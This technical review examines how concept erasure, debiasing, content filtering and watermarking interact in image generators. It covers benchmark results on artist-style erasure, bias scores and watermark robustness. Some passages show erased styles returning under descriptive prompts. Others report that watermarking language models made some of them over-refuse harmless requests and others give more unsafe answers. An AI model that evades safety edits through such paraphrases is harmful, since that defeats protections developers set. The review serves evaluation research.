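| Random artists, by name | 67.5% | 39.5% | 31.3% | 39.7% | 62.4% |

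All four methods remove most of the named style, but only MACE leaves the styles of similar artists mostly intact. In the sample pictures, most methods that erased Monet's style also failed to produce Camille Pissarro's.

Similarity explains only part of this. With UCE, similar artists lose about 38 percentage points and random ones lose 28, so erasing one painter's style damages other painters' styles in general. The damage is much smaller in other domains. After UCE erased an object, the classifier's success on similar objects fell from 94.5% to 86.0%, and for celebrities it fell only from 82.2% to 81.4%. Celebrities' names presumably overlap too, so the calculation above can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps styles are more fragile because they affect the entire picture, or because a small change can stop a classifier from recognising a Pissarro.

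The style classifier may also exaggerate the damage. Wei and colleagues checked their object classifier against hand-labelled pictures for four objects, and its agreement score fell from 0.97 on the unedited model to between 0.65 and 0.70 on edited ones. They did not run this check for styles, but if the style classifier has the same weakness, some of the styles counted as lost may still be there.

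FID improved from 111 for the unedited model to 86 after ESD, even though ESD damaged other styles more than any other method did. The reference images are everyday photographs, so a model that turns requested paintings into photographs can get a better score.

### Asking for a style without the name

A user can describe a style instead of naming the artist. EMMA's description of Van Gogh, for example, mentions starry nights, sunflowers, cypress trees and impasto brushwork. Wei and colleagues conclude that erased concepts often return under such indirect prompts. The effect is clearest with objects. After MACE erased an object, it appeared in 1.4% of pictures when the prompt named it and in 29.5% when the prompt described it at length.

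Erasure blocks an artist's name much more thoroughly than it blocks the style. After erasure with ESD, UCE or MACE, the name produces the style only 3% to 7% as often as before. Short descriptions still produce it 35% as often as before with ESD, 45% with UCE and 62% with MACE. The absolute figures for descriptions are small, but descriptions rarely produced a recognisable style in the unedited model either.

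Some of these pictures may be false alarms, since a classifier could label any field of sunflowers as Van Gogh. The descriptions also vary in quality. Wei and colleagues showed a sample to four people, who picked the right artist from five options 80% of the time.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the developer's aim. An edit that blocks an artist's name stops users from requesting that artist directly, but it does much less to stop pictures that look like the artist's work.

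### Where other benchmarks disagree

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) present EraseBench, which tests related concepts more systematically. For styles, they erased 15 artists from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked one or two similar artists for each, with CLIP as the classifier. They also described each erased artist's style without naming the artist.

| Method | Similar artists, EMMA | Similar artists, EraseBench | Short description, EMMA | Description, EraseBench |
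|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.7% | 69.0% | 18.6% | 80.7% |
| ESD | 20.0% | 40.3% | 6.5% | 61.9% |
| UCE | 30.2% | 61.0% | 8.4% | 52.2% |
| MACE | 58.1% | 49.2% | 11.6% | 36.7% |

EMMA and EraseBench both find that erasing one artist's style degrades the styles of similar artists, and that describing an erased style brings it back. MACE protects similar artists' styles best in EMMA, while UCE does in EraseBench. For resistance to descriptions, the order reverses completely.

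Differences in the classifiers and descriptions probably explain part of this. EraseBench's description of Van Gogh names Post-Impressionism, which gives both the model and CLIP a strong clue. The replacements also differ, since Amara and colleagues redirected erased concepts to an empty prompt, while EMMA's version of UCE used "art style". An empty prompt should be further from a painter's style than "art style" is, and so do more damage, but UCE did less damage in EraseBench. A developer can't safely choose a method from either ranking alone.

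EraseBench gives margins of about four points on these figures, so UCE's drop from 69.0% to 61.0% could be partly due to chance. The losses are much clearer for two methods designed to resist attacks. Similar artists' styles were recognisable in only 27.4% of pictures after AdvUnlearn and 22.8% after Receler.

Adding similar concepts to the retain set can help preserve them, but it can also weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat", adding tigers and panthers to the set improved pictures of those animals, but cats gradually reappeared. Adding houses, elephants and boats did not prevent the damage to similar concepts. In their tests, redirecting Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" did not reliably protect other styles.

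### When the damage reaches people

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark erases ten artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tests each erasure with about 10,000 varied prompts. UCE does much worse here than in EMMA. The requested style appears in 63.8% of pictures before the edit and in 36.3% after UCE, compared with 19.6% after MACE and 9.8% after ESD. UCE may do worse than in EMMA partly because the prompts are longer, since the words around an artist's name change its embedding.

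The detector is another possible reason. It is a vision-language model that compares each picture with three from the unedited model, and it doesn't always separate style from subject. In one published example, it classifies a picture as Manet's style partly because the man in it has a beard.

To measure spillover, Moon and colleagues took the 100 dictionary words closest to each artist's name in CLIP and generated ten pictures for each word. These are four of their examples after the erasure of Van Gogh, with the number of successful pictures out of ten:

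| Word in the prompt | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manet | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Renoir | 9 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Darwin | 9 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Woolf | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

UCE and MACE did less damage to the two painters than to Darwin and Woolf, who weren't painters. Perhaps CLIP places the surnames of famous Europeans close together, whatever they were famous for. There were only ten pictures per word, and the researchers picked these examples from a longer list.

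The averages over all ten artists are more reliable. The share of successful pictures for the nearby words fell from 48% to 37% with UCE, 24% with MACE and 20% with ESD. (The paper's summary table lists these averages under celebrities, but its results for individual artists show that they belong to styles.) FID on everyday captions hardly changed. With MACE it improved slightly, from 13.20 to 13.09, although the success rate for the nearby words had halved.

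Content restriction can cause the same kind of damage. After ESD erased nudity, violence and disturbing content together, the model failed to draw a baby in all ten attempts. The unedited model had succeeded every time.

### Does erasing artists change who appears?

EMMA's bias test uses ordinary scenes that have nothing to do with art, such as someone walking down a street with an umbrella. Each of the 15 scenes has a version with a person, one with a woman and one with a man. The edited model generates ten pictures for each version, and the gender score is

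$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[\text{sim}(I_n^{(i)}, I_m^{(i)})-\text{sim}(I_n^{(i)}, I_f^{(i)})\Bigr]$$

Here $I_n$ is a picture from the neutral prompt, and $I_m$ and $I_f$ are the matching pictures from the prompts for men and women. A positive score means the neutral pictures look more like the pictures of men. The ethnicity scores work the same way, with White people as the reference group and 10 scenes instead of 15.

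Wei and colleagues calculate similarity with CLIP and, in the supplement, with SSIM, which compares the structure of two images. These are the average scores after erasing ten artists separately:

| Score | Unedited | Concept Ablation | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, CLIP | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Gender, SSIM | 0.051 | 0.017 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Black, CLIP | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
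| Black, SSIM | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Asian, CLIP | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Asian, SSIM | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

With CLIP, the gender score roughly doubles for ESD, UCE and MACE, but it starts close to zero, so it rises by only 0.004 to 0.006.

The paper doesn't report how much more similar pictures are when they show the same gender, so we can't convert these changes into numbers of men and women. If this difference is $g$, and a share $m$ of the neutral pictures show men, the expected score is $g(2m-1)$. If $g$ is 0.05, a rise from 0.005 to 0.011 means a change from 55% to 61% men. If $g$ is 0.02, the same rise means a change from 62.5% to 77.5%, which users would be much more likely to notice.

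The bias tables also have no error bars. The unedited model's gender score comes from 15 scenes with ten pictures each. If the differences for individual pictures typically vary by 0.05, that score has a standard error of about 0.004, nearly as large as the reported changes. Every edited model is compared with this same baseline, so if the baseline was low by chance, most edits would seem to add bias. With CLIP, 15 of the 20 gender scores (four methods in five domains) are above the baseline, but with SSIM only seven are.

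Wei and colleagues argue that differences can be large in particular cases even when the average is small. In their pictures of people riding an elephant, an ESD edit aimed at clocks or cats makes the neutral version look more masculine. Such cases matter to users, but we can't tell from hand-picked examples how common the problem is.

The style results give little support to their further suggestion that more fine-tuning leads to larger changes in bias. UCE needs no training steps, yet its gender score moved by 0.004, compared with 0.006 for ESD after 200 steps.

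### A claim about ethnicity that the tables contradict

The paper reports that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias. The CLIP scores support the gender claim, since ESD's gender score is above the baseline in all five domains, but they contradict the ethnicity claim. ESD's scores for Black people are lower than the unedited model's in every domain, and its scores for Asian people are lower or the same. In the supplement, all ten of ESD's ethnicity scores are lower.

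Lower scores don't prove that ESD made the model fairer, however. The score can fall because neutral prompts produce a more varied mix of people, or because the model responds less to the words "Black" and "Asian". In the second case, the model might produce a White person when asked for a Black person. That picture would look more like those from neutral prompts, so the score would improve even though the model had become worse at following the prompt.

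The same problem affects EMMA's most favourable bias result. When Wei and colleagues used Forget-Me-Not to erase styles from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the CLIP gender score fell from 0.009 to 0.002, and both ethnicity scores fell too. But the classifier's success rate on similar artists also fell, from 53.3% to 19.3%. An edit that makes all pictures of people look more alike moves every bias score towards zero.

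The small rise in the gender score after EMMA's edits for unsafe content is also weaker evidence about nudity than it seems, because it is an average over seven separate edits and only one of them removes sexual content. The others remove things like violence, hate and self-harm, so the average could hide a strong effect from removing sexual content. SSIM and CLIP show the same direction for Concept Ablation and MACE but different directions for ESD and UCE.

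### Whose styles the tests protect

All 40 artists in EMMA are men, and Katsushika Hokusai is the only one from outside Western art. The ten artists in the bias test come from Western movements. EraseBench erases the styles of 15 European men. It includes Mary Cassatt and Berthe Morisot only to show how erasing Degas affects similar artists, and the sample pictures show a marked change in Cassatt's style. All the artists whose styles these benchmarks erase are dead, although company rules mostly concern living artists.

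The way researchers choose concepts makes this imbalance worse. Amara and colleagues left out any concept that models consistently drew poorly. This is sensible for measuring damage, because a model can't lose a style it never had, but it also excludes traditions that are rare in the training data.

Those traditions may be especially vulnerable. If a model was trained on few Japanese prints, much of what it learned about them may be tied to Hokusai's name. Redirecting his name to "art style" could then replace Japanese features with the model's default ones, which may well be Western. EMMA doesn't test this, because it reports one average for all 40 artists. A direct test would be to erase Hokusai, generate pictures in the style of Hiroshige and other printmakers, and compare how much those styles degrade with how much Pissarro's does when Monet is erased.

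The only relevant case in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark is Frida Kahlo, the only woman among its ten artists and the only one from outside Europe and the United States. When ESD or Receler was used to remove her style, the model lost about two thirds of its ability to draw the words closest to her name, more than for any other artist. The average losses were 58% with ESD and 52% with Receler. With UCE and MACE, the loss was greater for some other artists than for her. One artist is too few to show a pattern, and we can't tell from the totals whether the affected words were related to Mexico.

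The choice of detector could also determine which artistic tradition seems to suffer more when a model suppresses artists' styles. When Moon and colleagues tested two vision-language models on generated art, InternVL recognised 93% of Impressionist pictures but only 73% of those in the style of ukiyo-e, the Japanese print tradition. Qwen recognised 62% of the Impressionist pictures and 96% of the ukiyo-e ones.

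In another cultural example from EraseBench, the erased concept is "kimono" and the similar one is the hanbok, a traditional Korean garment. An edit that confused the two would remove Korean clothing when the target was Japanese. Amara and colleagues combine this result with those for miniskirts, tattoos and bare shoulders, so we can't tell how the hanbok was affected.

### Artists known for nudes

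Style suppression may also affect content restriction. EMMA's artists include Egon Schiele and Amedeo Modigliani, both known for nudes. Adding either name to a prompt might make a nude picture more likely, so erasing the name could reduce nudity, as may have happened in UCE's joint edit. None of these three benchmarks reports how much nudity a model produces before and after erasing an artist.

Conversely, an edit that removes nudity could damage these artists' styles, even in their clothed portraits. EraseBench comes closest to testing this, since it erases "nudity" and then prompts the model for the Venus de Milo. But the published score combines results for the statue with those for gymnastic clothing, boxing and weapons, and also counts how well each erasure worked, so a method could score well overall even if the model can no longer produce the statue.

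## How marking output as machine-made interacts with the other goals

Output marking, the other provenance goal, relies on two kinds of mark. The first is signed metadata. Under C2PA, the technical standard behind Content Credentials, software cryptographically signs a record of the file's origin so that later tampering can be detected. The second is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the image that a matching detector can read.

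Whether a mark can clash with debiasing or content restriction depends mainly on when the developer adds it. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes watermarks added to a finished picture, those that alter the generation process, and those built into the model's weights. Signed metadata and watermarks of the first type are added after the model has made the picture, so they don't affect what it draws and edits to the model can't damage them. Companies mostly use watermarks of this type. But whoever runs a downloaded model also controls any separate marking step, so a developer who releases the weights has a reason to build the mark into them, and debiasing and erasure also change the weights.

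Even a watermark added late can affect programs that read the picture afterwards. *Hide and Seek* (Yao, Grosz and colleagues, 2024) found that an invisible watermark slightly lowered the accuracy of face recognition, mostly for difficult poses and expressions. A safety filter or a classifier that counts women and men might also respond a little differently to marked pictures. A developer can avoid this by running those programs before adding the mark.

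### Watermarks that change what a language model refuses

The clearest measured conflict between marking and safety comes from language models, not image models. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, tested two watermarks on seven models with up to 27 billion parameters.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. The first watermark, KGW, uses the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the score of every green token. A detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If a text has $T$ tokens, $g$ of them green, and chance alone would make a share $\gamma$ green, the detector computes

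$$z = \frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, a text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. If it contains 80, $z$ is 4.9, which would almost never happen by chance.

Safety suffers because the lists are unrelated to the tokens' meaning. With $\delta = 2$, a green token's odds against a red one grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with a refusing word 90% of the time and a complying word 10% of the time. The complying word's probability rises to 45% if only that word is green, and falls to 1.5% if only the refusing word is green.

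Verma and colleagues ran the models on 3,819 risky prompts and on 680 harmless ones that sound risky, such as "How to kill a Python process". Phi-3-Mini became too cautious, and its refusals of harmless prompts rose by 14.2% with KGW and by 43.5% with the second watermark, Gumbel. It also gave fewer unsafe answers, but apparently only because it refused more of everything. Qwen2-7B's refusals of harmless prompts fell by 7.0% with KGW and 9.1% with Gumbel, while its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B refused harmless prompts about as often as before but gave more unsafe answers.

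It is unclear whether these figures are relative changes or percentage points. Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the 680 harmless prompts before marking, so a 43.5% increase would mean about 44 more refusals if it is relative, or nearly 300 if it is in percentage points.

Even large models like Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers with both watermarks. Truthfulness fell less in some of the larger models, and barely fell in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B.

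One model may become stricter and another laxer because, as Verma and colleagues suggest, the words a model needs for refusing may fall on the red list more often in some models than in others. The start of the answer could make this worse. The software often inserts the same text just before the answer for every prompt, so the same lists would apply to the first word of every answer. If a model's usual refusing word were red there, it would refuse less often in general, as Qwen2-7B did. A different watermark key could then make the same model refuse more often.

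The Gumbel watermark replaces the random draw with numbers derived from a key. Averaged over all possible keys, this leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but a company that uses one key doesn't get that average. This may help explain why the watermark causes trouble.

### Keeping the best of several marked answers

The remedy is simple. The system generates two to four marked answers, a separate model trained on human preferences scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and marking lowers the average score by $\varepsilon$, then the best of $n$ marked answers differs from a single unmarked answer by at least

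$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi\log 2}}\sqrt{\log n}-\varepsilon$$

on average. The first term is $0.56\sigma$ for two answers, $0.80\sigma$ for four and $1.13\sigma$ for sixteen, so most of the benefit comes early. In the experiments, the best of four marked answers was about as truthful as an unmarked one or more so, and unsafe answers fell too. The watermark stayed readable. With LLaMA and KGW, the detector missed 6.5% of marked texts when the model wrote one answer and 6.4% when the system chose from two.

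The Gumbel watermark had to be modified first because, with a fixed key, it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. The modified version adds a random draw but no longer guarantees that tokens keep their original probabilities on average. When only two tokens are possible, one that should appear 90% of the time appears about 82% of the time.

The comparison somewhat overstates the remedy's benefit, because the unmarked model got only one try. Choosing the best of four would improve unmarked answers as well, and if marked and unmarked scores vary equally, the gap of $\varepsilon$ between them remains. The remedy can make a marked system as safe as the old one, but generation takes two to four times as much computation.

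Choosing outputs by fluency instead of by preference score didn't work, and with the KGW watermark it brought no improvement. This fits what happens with image models, where the usual quality scores often don't reflect a loss of safety.

### Could a watermark change who appears in a picture?

Verma and colleagues didn't measure fairness, and no published study appears to have counted the people in a model's pictures before and after watermarking, though there are reasons to do so.

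Some image generators also predict tokens, each representing part of a picture. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a watermark for such a generator, they noticed that marking the compressed picture could change its content as well as its fine detail. Their models were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and drew objects by category, so the experiment provides little evidence about gender or ethnicity.

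Some watermarks for diffusion models put a pattern into the starting noise. That noise affects what the model draws, and Becker and colleagues reduced nudity by adjusting only that noise. A pattern that closely resembles ordinary noise should do little harm, but a developer could easily check by generating a few hundred pictures of doctors with the watermark and a few hundred without.

Generating several marked pictures and keeping the best might undo a loss of safety here too. It is less promising for fairness, which depends on the balance across many pictures. If the scoring model gives slightly higher scores to pictures of one group, always keeping the highest-scoring picture will make the results less balanced.

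### Ownership marks in image classifiers

A related conflict involves marks that prove who owns a model or dataset, rather than marks that show a machine made a picture. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 image classifiers to test whether ownership marks work alongside differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example, and adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist tiny input changes designed to fool it.

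One watermark consists of 100 out-of-place pictures with labels the owner chose. A model that returns those labels for the pictures was probably trained on them.

| Measure | Digits | Clothing | Small colour photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark labels recalled, watermark only | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| The same, with private training | 36% | 30% | 12% |
| Accuracy under attack, adversarial training only | 95% | 69% | 82% |
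| The same, with the watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |

Private training almost wiped out the watermark, leaving recall in the last column close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. The watermark works only if the model memorises a few odd examples, which private training is designed to prevent. The watermark survived adversarial training, but the model became easier to fool.

A second type of mark, radioactive data, consists of faint changes made to some training pictures so that an owner can later recognise models trained on them. Private training weakened the signal without removing it, but adversarial training reduced it to almost nothing, probably because adversarial training alters every picture and the marked ones no longer stand out.

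Weakening one protection to save the other didn't produce a good compromise. Applying private training only to the ordinary pictures restored recall of the watermark labels to 97% for digits and 99% for clothing, and raised it to 67% for the photos, but it is debatable whether such a model still counts as private. The equivalent change to adversarial training achieved little.

Dataset inference was the only method that conflicted with neither protection. It looks for traces left by the owner's training data, without adding anything to the model. But it can lead to a false accusation against a developer whose data merely resembles the owner's.

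In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) survey many pairs of protections and risks in classifiers, and suspect that overfitting and memorisation explain most of the interactions. The survey reports that private training can widen the gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups, and that adversarial training can widen the gap between classes. It has much less evidence on watermarks and fairness, citing one work for the claim that watermarks could worsen discrimination if they rely on adding bias to the training data. Mislabelled examples from rare classes make effective watermarks because models memorise them well, so a minority group might be harmed if its pictures were the rare ones. The survey lists whether fairness training weakens protection against model theft as an unexplored question.

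An ownership mark can also affect an image generator's ordinary output. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a mark that makes a model draw a chosen picture in response to a secret prompt. This worked well when the secret prompt was a rare string. When it was a common phrase such as "A photo of" followed by the rare string, traces of the chosen picture also appeared for ordinary prompts containing the phrase.

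### What later edits do to a mark in the weights

A developer who builds a watermark into a text-to-image model and then debiases the model or erases a concept such as nudity needs to know whether the watermark survives. There seems to be no published test of whether watermarks survive concept erasure. The closest evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning.

Rebuffi and colleagues put a 64-bit message either into the network that generates the compressed picture or into the decoder that expands it. Averaged over tests such as compression and cropping, their detector read 94.8% of the bits correctly with the mark in a diffusion network and 96.8% with the mark in its decoder (guessing would give 50%). Image quality was slightly better with the mark in the network (an FID of 10.90 against 11.48). But LoRA fine-tuning can erase a mark in the network, while no change to the network affects a mark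 in the decoder.

UCE, ESD and most of the other edits in the earlier experiments change the denoising network or the text encoder, not the decoder, so a mark in the decoder should survive them. A mark in the denoising network is at more risk, especially from methods that retrain many weights. UCE might damage the mark less because it recalculates only some of the cross-attention matrices, but someone would have to measure that.

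Rebuffi and colleagues added the watermark by fine-tuning the network on marked pictures. As a precaution, a developer could also mark the pictures used for later debiasing or erasure, so that this training should reinforce the watermark instead of weakening it.

*Cert-LAS* (2026) put an ownership mark into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then taught the model new subjects with LoRA, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion. The sample pictures show no visible loss of quality, so the mark didn't seem to stop the model from learning. This is mildly reassuring, but the pictures don't show whether the mark would interfere with an edit that removes something from the model.

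Several papers liken watermark loss to concept erasure. *On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) treats a hidden watermark as a "concept" that a model could learn to leave out, and Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Editing Away the Evidence*. Neither comparison measures how erasing nudity or Van Gogh's style affects a watermark. The tables in *Editing Away the Evidence* can't serve as evidence because the paper calls them "hypothetical but realistic".

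The analogy is also loose, because a watermark that appears in every picture isn't tied to any particular word in the prompt. An edit that targets a word, such as an artist's name, would damage the watermark only by accident.

Watermarks can help with erasure. *Invisible Watermarks, Visible Gains* (2025) designs watermarks that make unlearning easier, and tests them on 50 painting styles and 20 objects in Stable Diffusion. It reports that, of the methods compared, its own best balanced erasing the target with keeping everything else. These watermarks guide the unlearning, so a company would still need another one to label its output.

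### Does detection work equally well for everyone?

A watermark that doesn't change what the pictures show can still lead to unequal treatment of people if the detector works better on some pictures than on others. This is also true of watermarks added after generation, so keeping the watermark out of the model doesn't prevent this problem.

Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Flagged?*, knew of no published test of whether watermark detection varies with the people or culture an image shows. They have reason to expect that it does, because how well a watermark holds depends on colour, texture and fine detail, which vary with skin, hair, fabrics and artistic traditions. They also cite a study in which JPEG compression reduced face recognition accuracy by up to 34% for darker skin tones. Because that study measured face recognition rather than watermark detection, it shows only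 that a routine operation can affect groups differently.

Researchers have measured group differences in watermark detection for text and sound. Essays by non-native English speakers who used permitted AI help carried stronger watermark signals than those by native speakers, so detectors wrongly flagged them more often. AudioMarkBench is the only one of seven major watermark benchmarks to report results by group. In its tests, some distortions led detectors to falsely detect watermarks in women's speech more often than in men's.

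A watermark detector can make two kinds of error, which harm different people. If it finds a watermark in a real photograph, the photographer may be accused of faking it. If it misses the watermark in a generated picture, the person shown may struggle to prove that the scene never happened. Nemecek and colleagues therefore want each error rate measured separately for each group, which laws requiring watermarks don't demand. Setting a different threshold for each group could even out the error rates, but the detector would first have to classify people by group, as with separate thresholds for safety filters.

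Debiasing makes such tests more important. If a watermark detector was developed mostly on pictures of white people and a developer then diversifies the image model's output, more of the pictures will be of a kind nobody has tested the detector on. The detector could then miss a larger share of watermarks, even though the watermark hasn't changed.

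## Technical methods for settling conflicts

Researchers have also designed methods to deal with these conflicts. The simplest act on one goal at a time, so that two corrections can't make conflicting changes to a picture.

### Steering away from one kind of harm at a time

The best-measured conflict is among content restrictions. SLD, the safety guidance method of Schramowski and colleagues, uses a single prompt to steer images away from 20 keywords in seven categories of harm. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer list gives more protection. They ran 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts through two versions of Stable Diffusion and varied the categories that SLD steered away from. The table shows the percentage of images that a detector flagged as harmful.

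| Steering away from | Sexual prompts, version 1.5 | Violent prompts, version 1.5 | Sexual prompts, version 3 | Violent prompts, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 | 50.2 | 30.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 | 7.8 | 33.0 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 | 40.4 | 22.8 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 30.2 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 24.0 |

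In version 1.5, steering away from only sexual content almost eliminated harmful images for sexual prompts, but when the model steered away from all seven categories, nearly half the images were still harmful.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The direction of sexual content is $(1,0)$ and that of hateful content is $(-0.5,0.87)$, so they partly oppose each other. Their average is about $(0.25,0.43)$, and steering away from it removes sexual content with only a quarter of the force of steering away from sexual content alone. Steering away from hate alone moves the picture by $(0.5,-0.87)$, which is partly towards sexual content. SLD combines the keywords in one prompt rather than averaging directions, but Xiang and colleagues found a similar dilution when they compared the combined direction with those of the separate categories.

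The evidence for dilution is strong, but the evidence that the wrong category does active harm is weaker. The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% is near the edge of what chance could produce with 500 prompts. It did not recur in version 3, and it almost disappeared when the researchers described hate in more detail. Dilution was also milder in version 3, especially for violent prompts, where the full list did almost as well as violence alone. Combining categories can also help. In version 1.5, steering away from hate and sexual content together reduced violent images more than steering away from either one alone.

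To avoid the dilution, Xiang and colleagues developed Conflict-aware Adaptive Safety Guidance (CASG), which uses only the most relevant category at each step:

1. For each category $h_i$, the network predicts the noise with that category's keywords as the prompt. Subtracting its prediction for an empty prompt leaves $g_i$, the direction in which the category would pull the picture. The same calculation with the user's prompt gives $g_p$.
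2. The program compares each category's direction with the prompt's and picks the category with the highest cosine similarity, $\cos\theta_i=\frac{g_i\cdot g_p}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$.
3. SLD steers away from that category alone. At the next step, the program chooses again.

A second version works with SAFREE, which removes unwanted concepts from the prompt embedding before generation. If $P_i$ is the projection onto the subspace for category $i$, then $(I-P_i)p$ is what remains of the prompt embedding $p$ after removing that category. The program removes the category that leaves the smallest remainder, because that category makes up the largest part of the prompt.

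Both versions reduced the percentage of harmful images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four sets of risky prompts:

| Method | I2P | T2VSafetyBench | Unsafe Diffusion | CoProV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 42.2 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 28.2 |
| SLD | 12.7 | 25.2 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
| SLD with CASG | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| SAFREE | 20.0 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 14.2 |
| SAFREE with CASG | 18.9 | 37.5 | 17.5 | 11.8 |

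Quality on everyday captions hardly changed when CASG was added to SLD. The FID was 52.00 with it and 52.11 without it.

CASG's largest improvement, on T2VSafetyBench, depends heavily on the choice of keywords. When Xiang and colleagues replaced SLD's keywords with synonyms, SLD's harmful rate fell from 25.2% to 14.8% without CASG. Adding CASG lowered it further to 10.6%, a reduction of 4.2 percentage points, compared with 15.4 with the original keywords. A developer who uses SLD could try better keywords first, since changing them adds no computation at generation.

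Choosing the category in advance worked less well. When GPT-4o classified each prompt before SLD ran, the result almost matched CASG on T2VSafetyBench, at 12.3%, but was 20.1% on Unsafe Diffusion, worse than SLD alone. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to misclassified prompts and to keeping the category fixed during generation. They did not test CASG with its first choice frozen, which would show how much repeating the choice contributes.

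CASG slows SLD because each category needs its own noise prediction. On an H100, a high-end graphics chip, an image took 4.0 seconds with SLD alone, 5.0 with CASG and two categories, and 10.3 with all seven. The SAFREE version of CASG added only 0.08 seconds to SAFREE's 3.9 seconds per image, since it compares embeddings and needs no extra predictions.

CASG settles conflicts among kinds of harmful content, and Xiang and colleagues did not measure fairness. Fairness would be hard to add as an eighth category, because CASG can detect violence in a single half-finished image, but detecting an excess of men requires comparing many images. CASG might also affect who appears in the images, though nobody seems to have measured this. It applies the correction for sexual content at full strength, and if the direction of that correction overlaps with the direction for "woman", a stronger correction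 could remove more women.

### Keeping edits out of each other's way

Another approach applies several edits at once but prevents each from changing what the others depend on. UCE attempts this with a preserve list, but it balances preservation against its other objectives, so protected concepts can still drift. *ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes preservation a condition that every edit must meet.

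Let $T_0$ be a table whose columns are the embeddings of concepts to protect. ACE calculates a matrix $P$ for which $PT_0=0$ and allows only changes of the form $\Delta P$ to the attention matrix $W$. Then

$$(W+\Delta P)\,T_0 = WT_0$$

whatever $\Delta$ is, so the protected concepts keep their old outputs. If the only protected concept is $(0,1)$, for instance, $P$ deletes the second number of every embedding, and no permitted change can affect $(0,1)$.

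The more an unwanted concept overlaps with the listed concepts, the larger the edit has to be, and a larger edit disturbs unlisted concepts more. For example, multiplying by $P$ turns an unwanted concept at $(0.6,0.8)$ into $(0.6,0)$, so the edit has to be $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, times as large to change the concept's output by the same amount as before. For a concept at $(0.1,0.995)$, it would have to be ten times as large.

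ACE works in three steps. It first sets up the erasure without worrying about preservation, then restricts the change with $P$. The third step deals with attention, where erased and ordinary words meet again after passing through the edited matrices. ACE removes from the erased word's new output whatever it shares with the outputs of ordinary words. For the key matrix, with $T_1$ as the unwanted embeddings, $S'$ as their replacement outputs and $P''$ as the projection calculated from the ordinary words' values, it minimises

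$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)\,T_1 - S'P''\rVert^2$$

The value matrix gets the same treatment with the roles of keys and values exchanged.

Implementing ACE requires two corrections to the published mathematics. The main text says to discard the directions with zero eigenvalues, but the appendix shows that those are the ones $P$ requires. The final formula also uses the inverse of $P$, which doesn't exist if $P$ protects anything. The intended operation is probably a pseudoinverse, the usual substitute.

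The protection also seems to be approximate in practice. Wang and colleagues chose 500 dimensions for the projection in Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose embeddings have 768. If the protection were exact, the list of concepts would determine how many dimensions the projection has. Ordinary language presumably uses every dimension a little, so ACE has to treat the least used ones as unused.

After 1,000 erasures, ACE left much more of the model intact than UCE did:

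| Measure | Original | UCE | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images with nudity | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| CLIP score on everyday captions | 31.43 | 22.10 | 29.20 |
| FID on everyday captions | 14.37 | 69.17 | 47.36 |

Wang and colleagues describe the images after 1,000 erasures as indistinguishable from the original model's, but the FID is more than three times the original's, which contradicts this. ACE is still clearly an improvement on UCE.

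The debiasing results cover five professions. The average gender deviation, where 0 is an even split, fell from 0.73 in the original model to 0.17 with UCE and 0.12 with ACE. ACE's largest improvement over UCE was for images of analysts, where the deviation fell from 0.25 to 0.12. ACE was also about 80 times faster than UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (82 against 6,450, in a unit the paper doesn't give).

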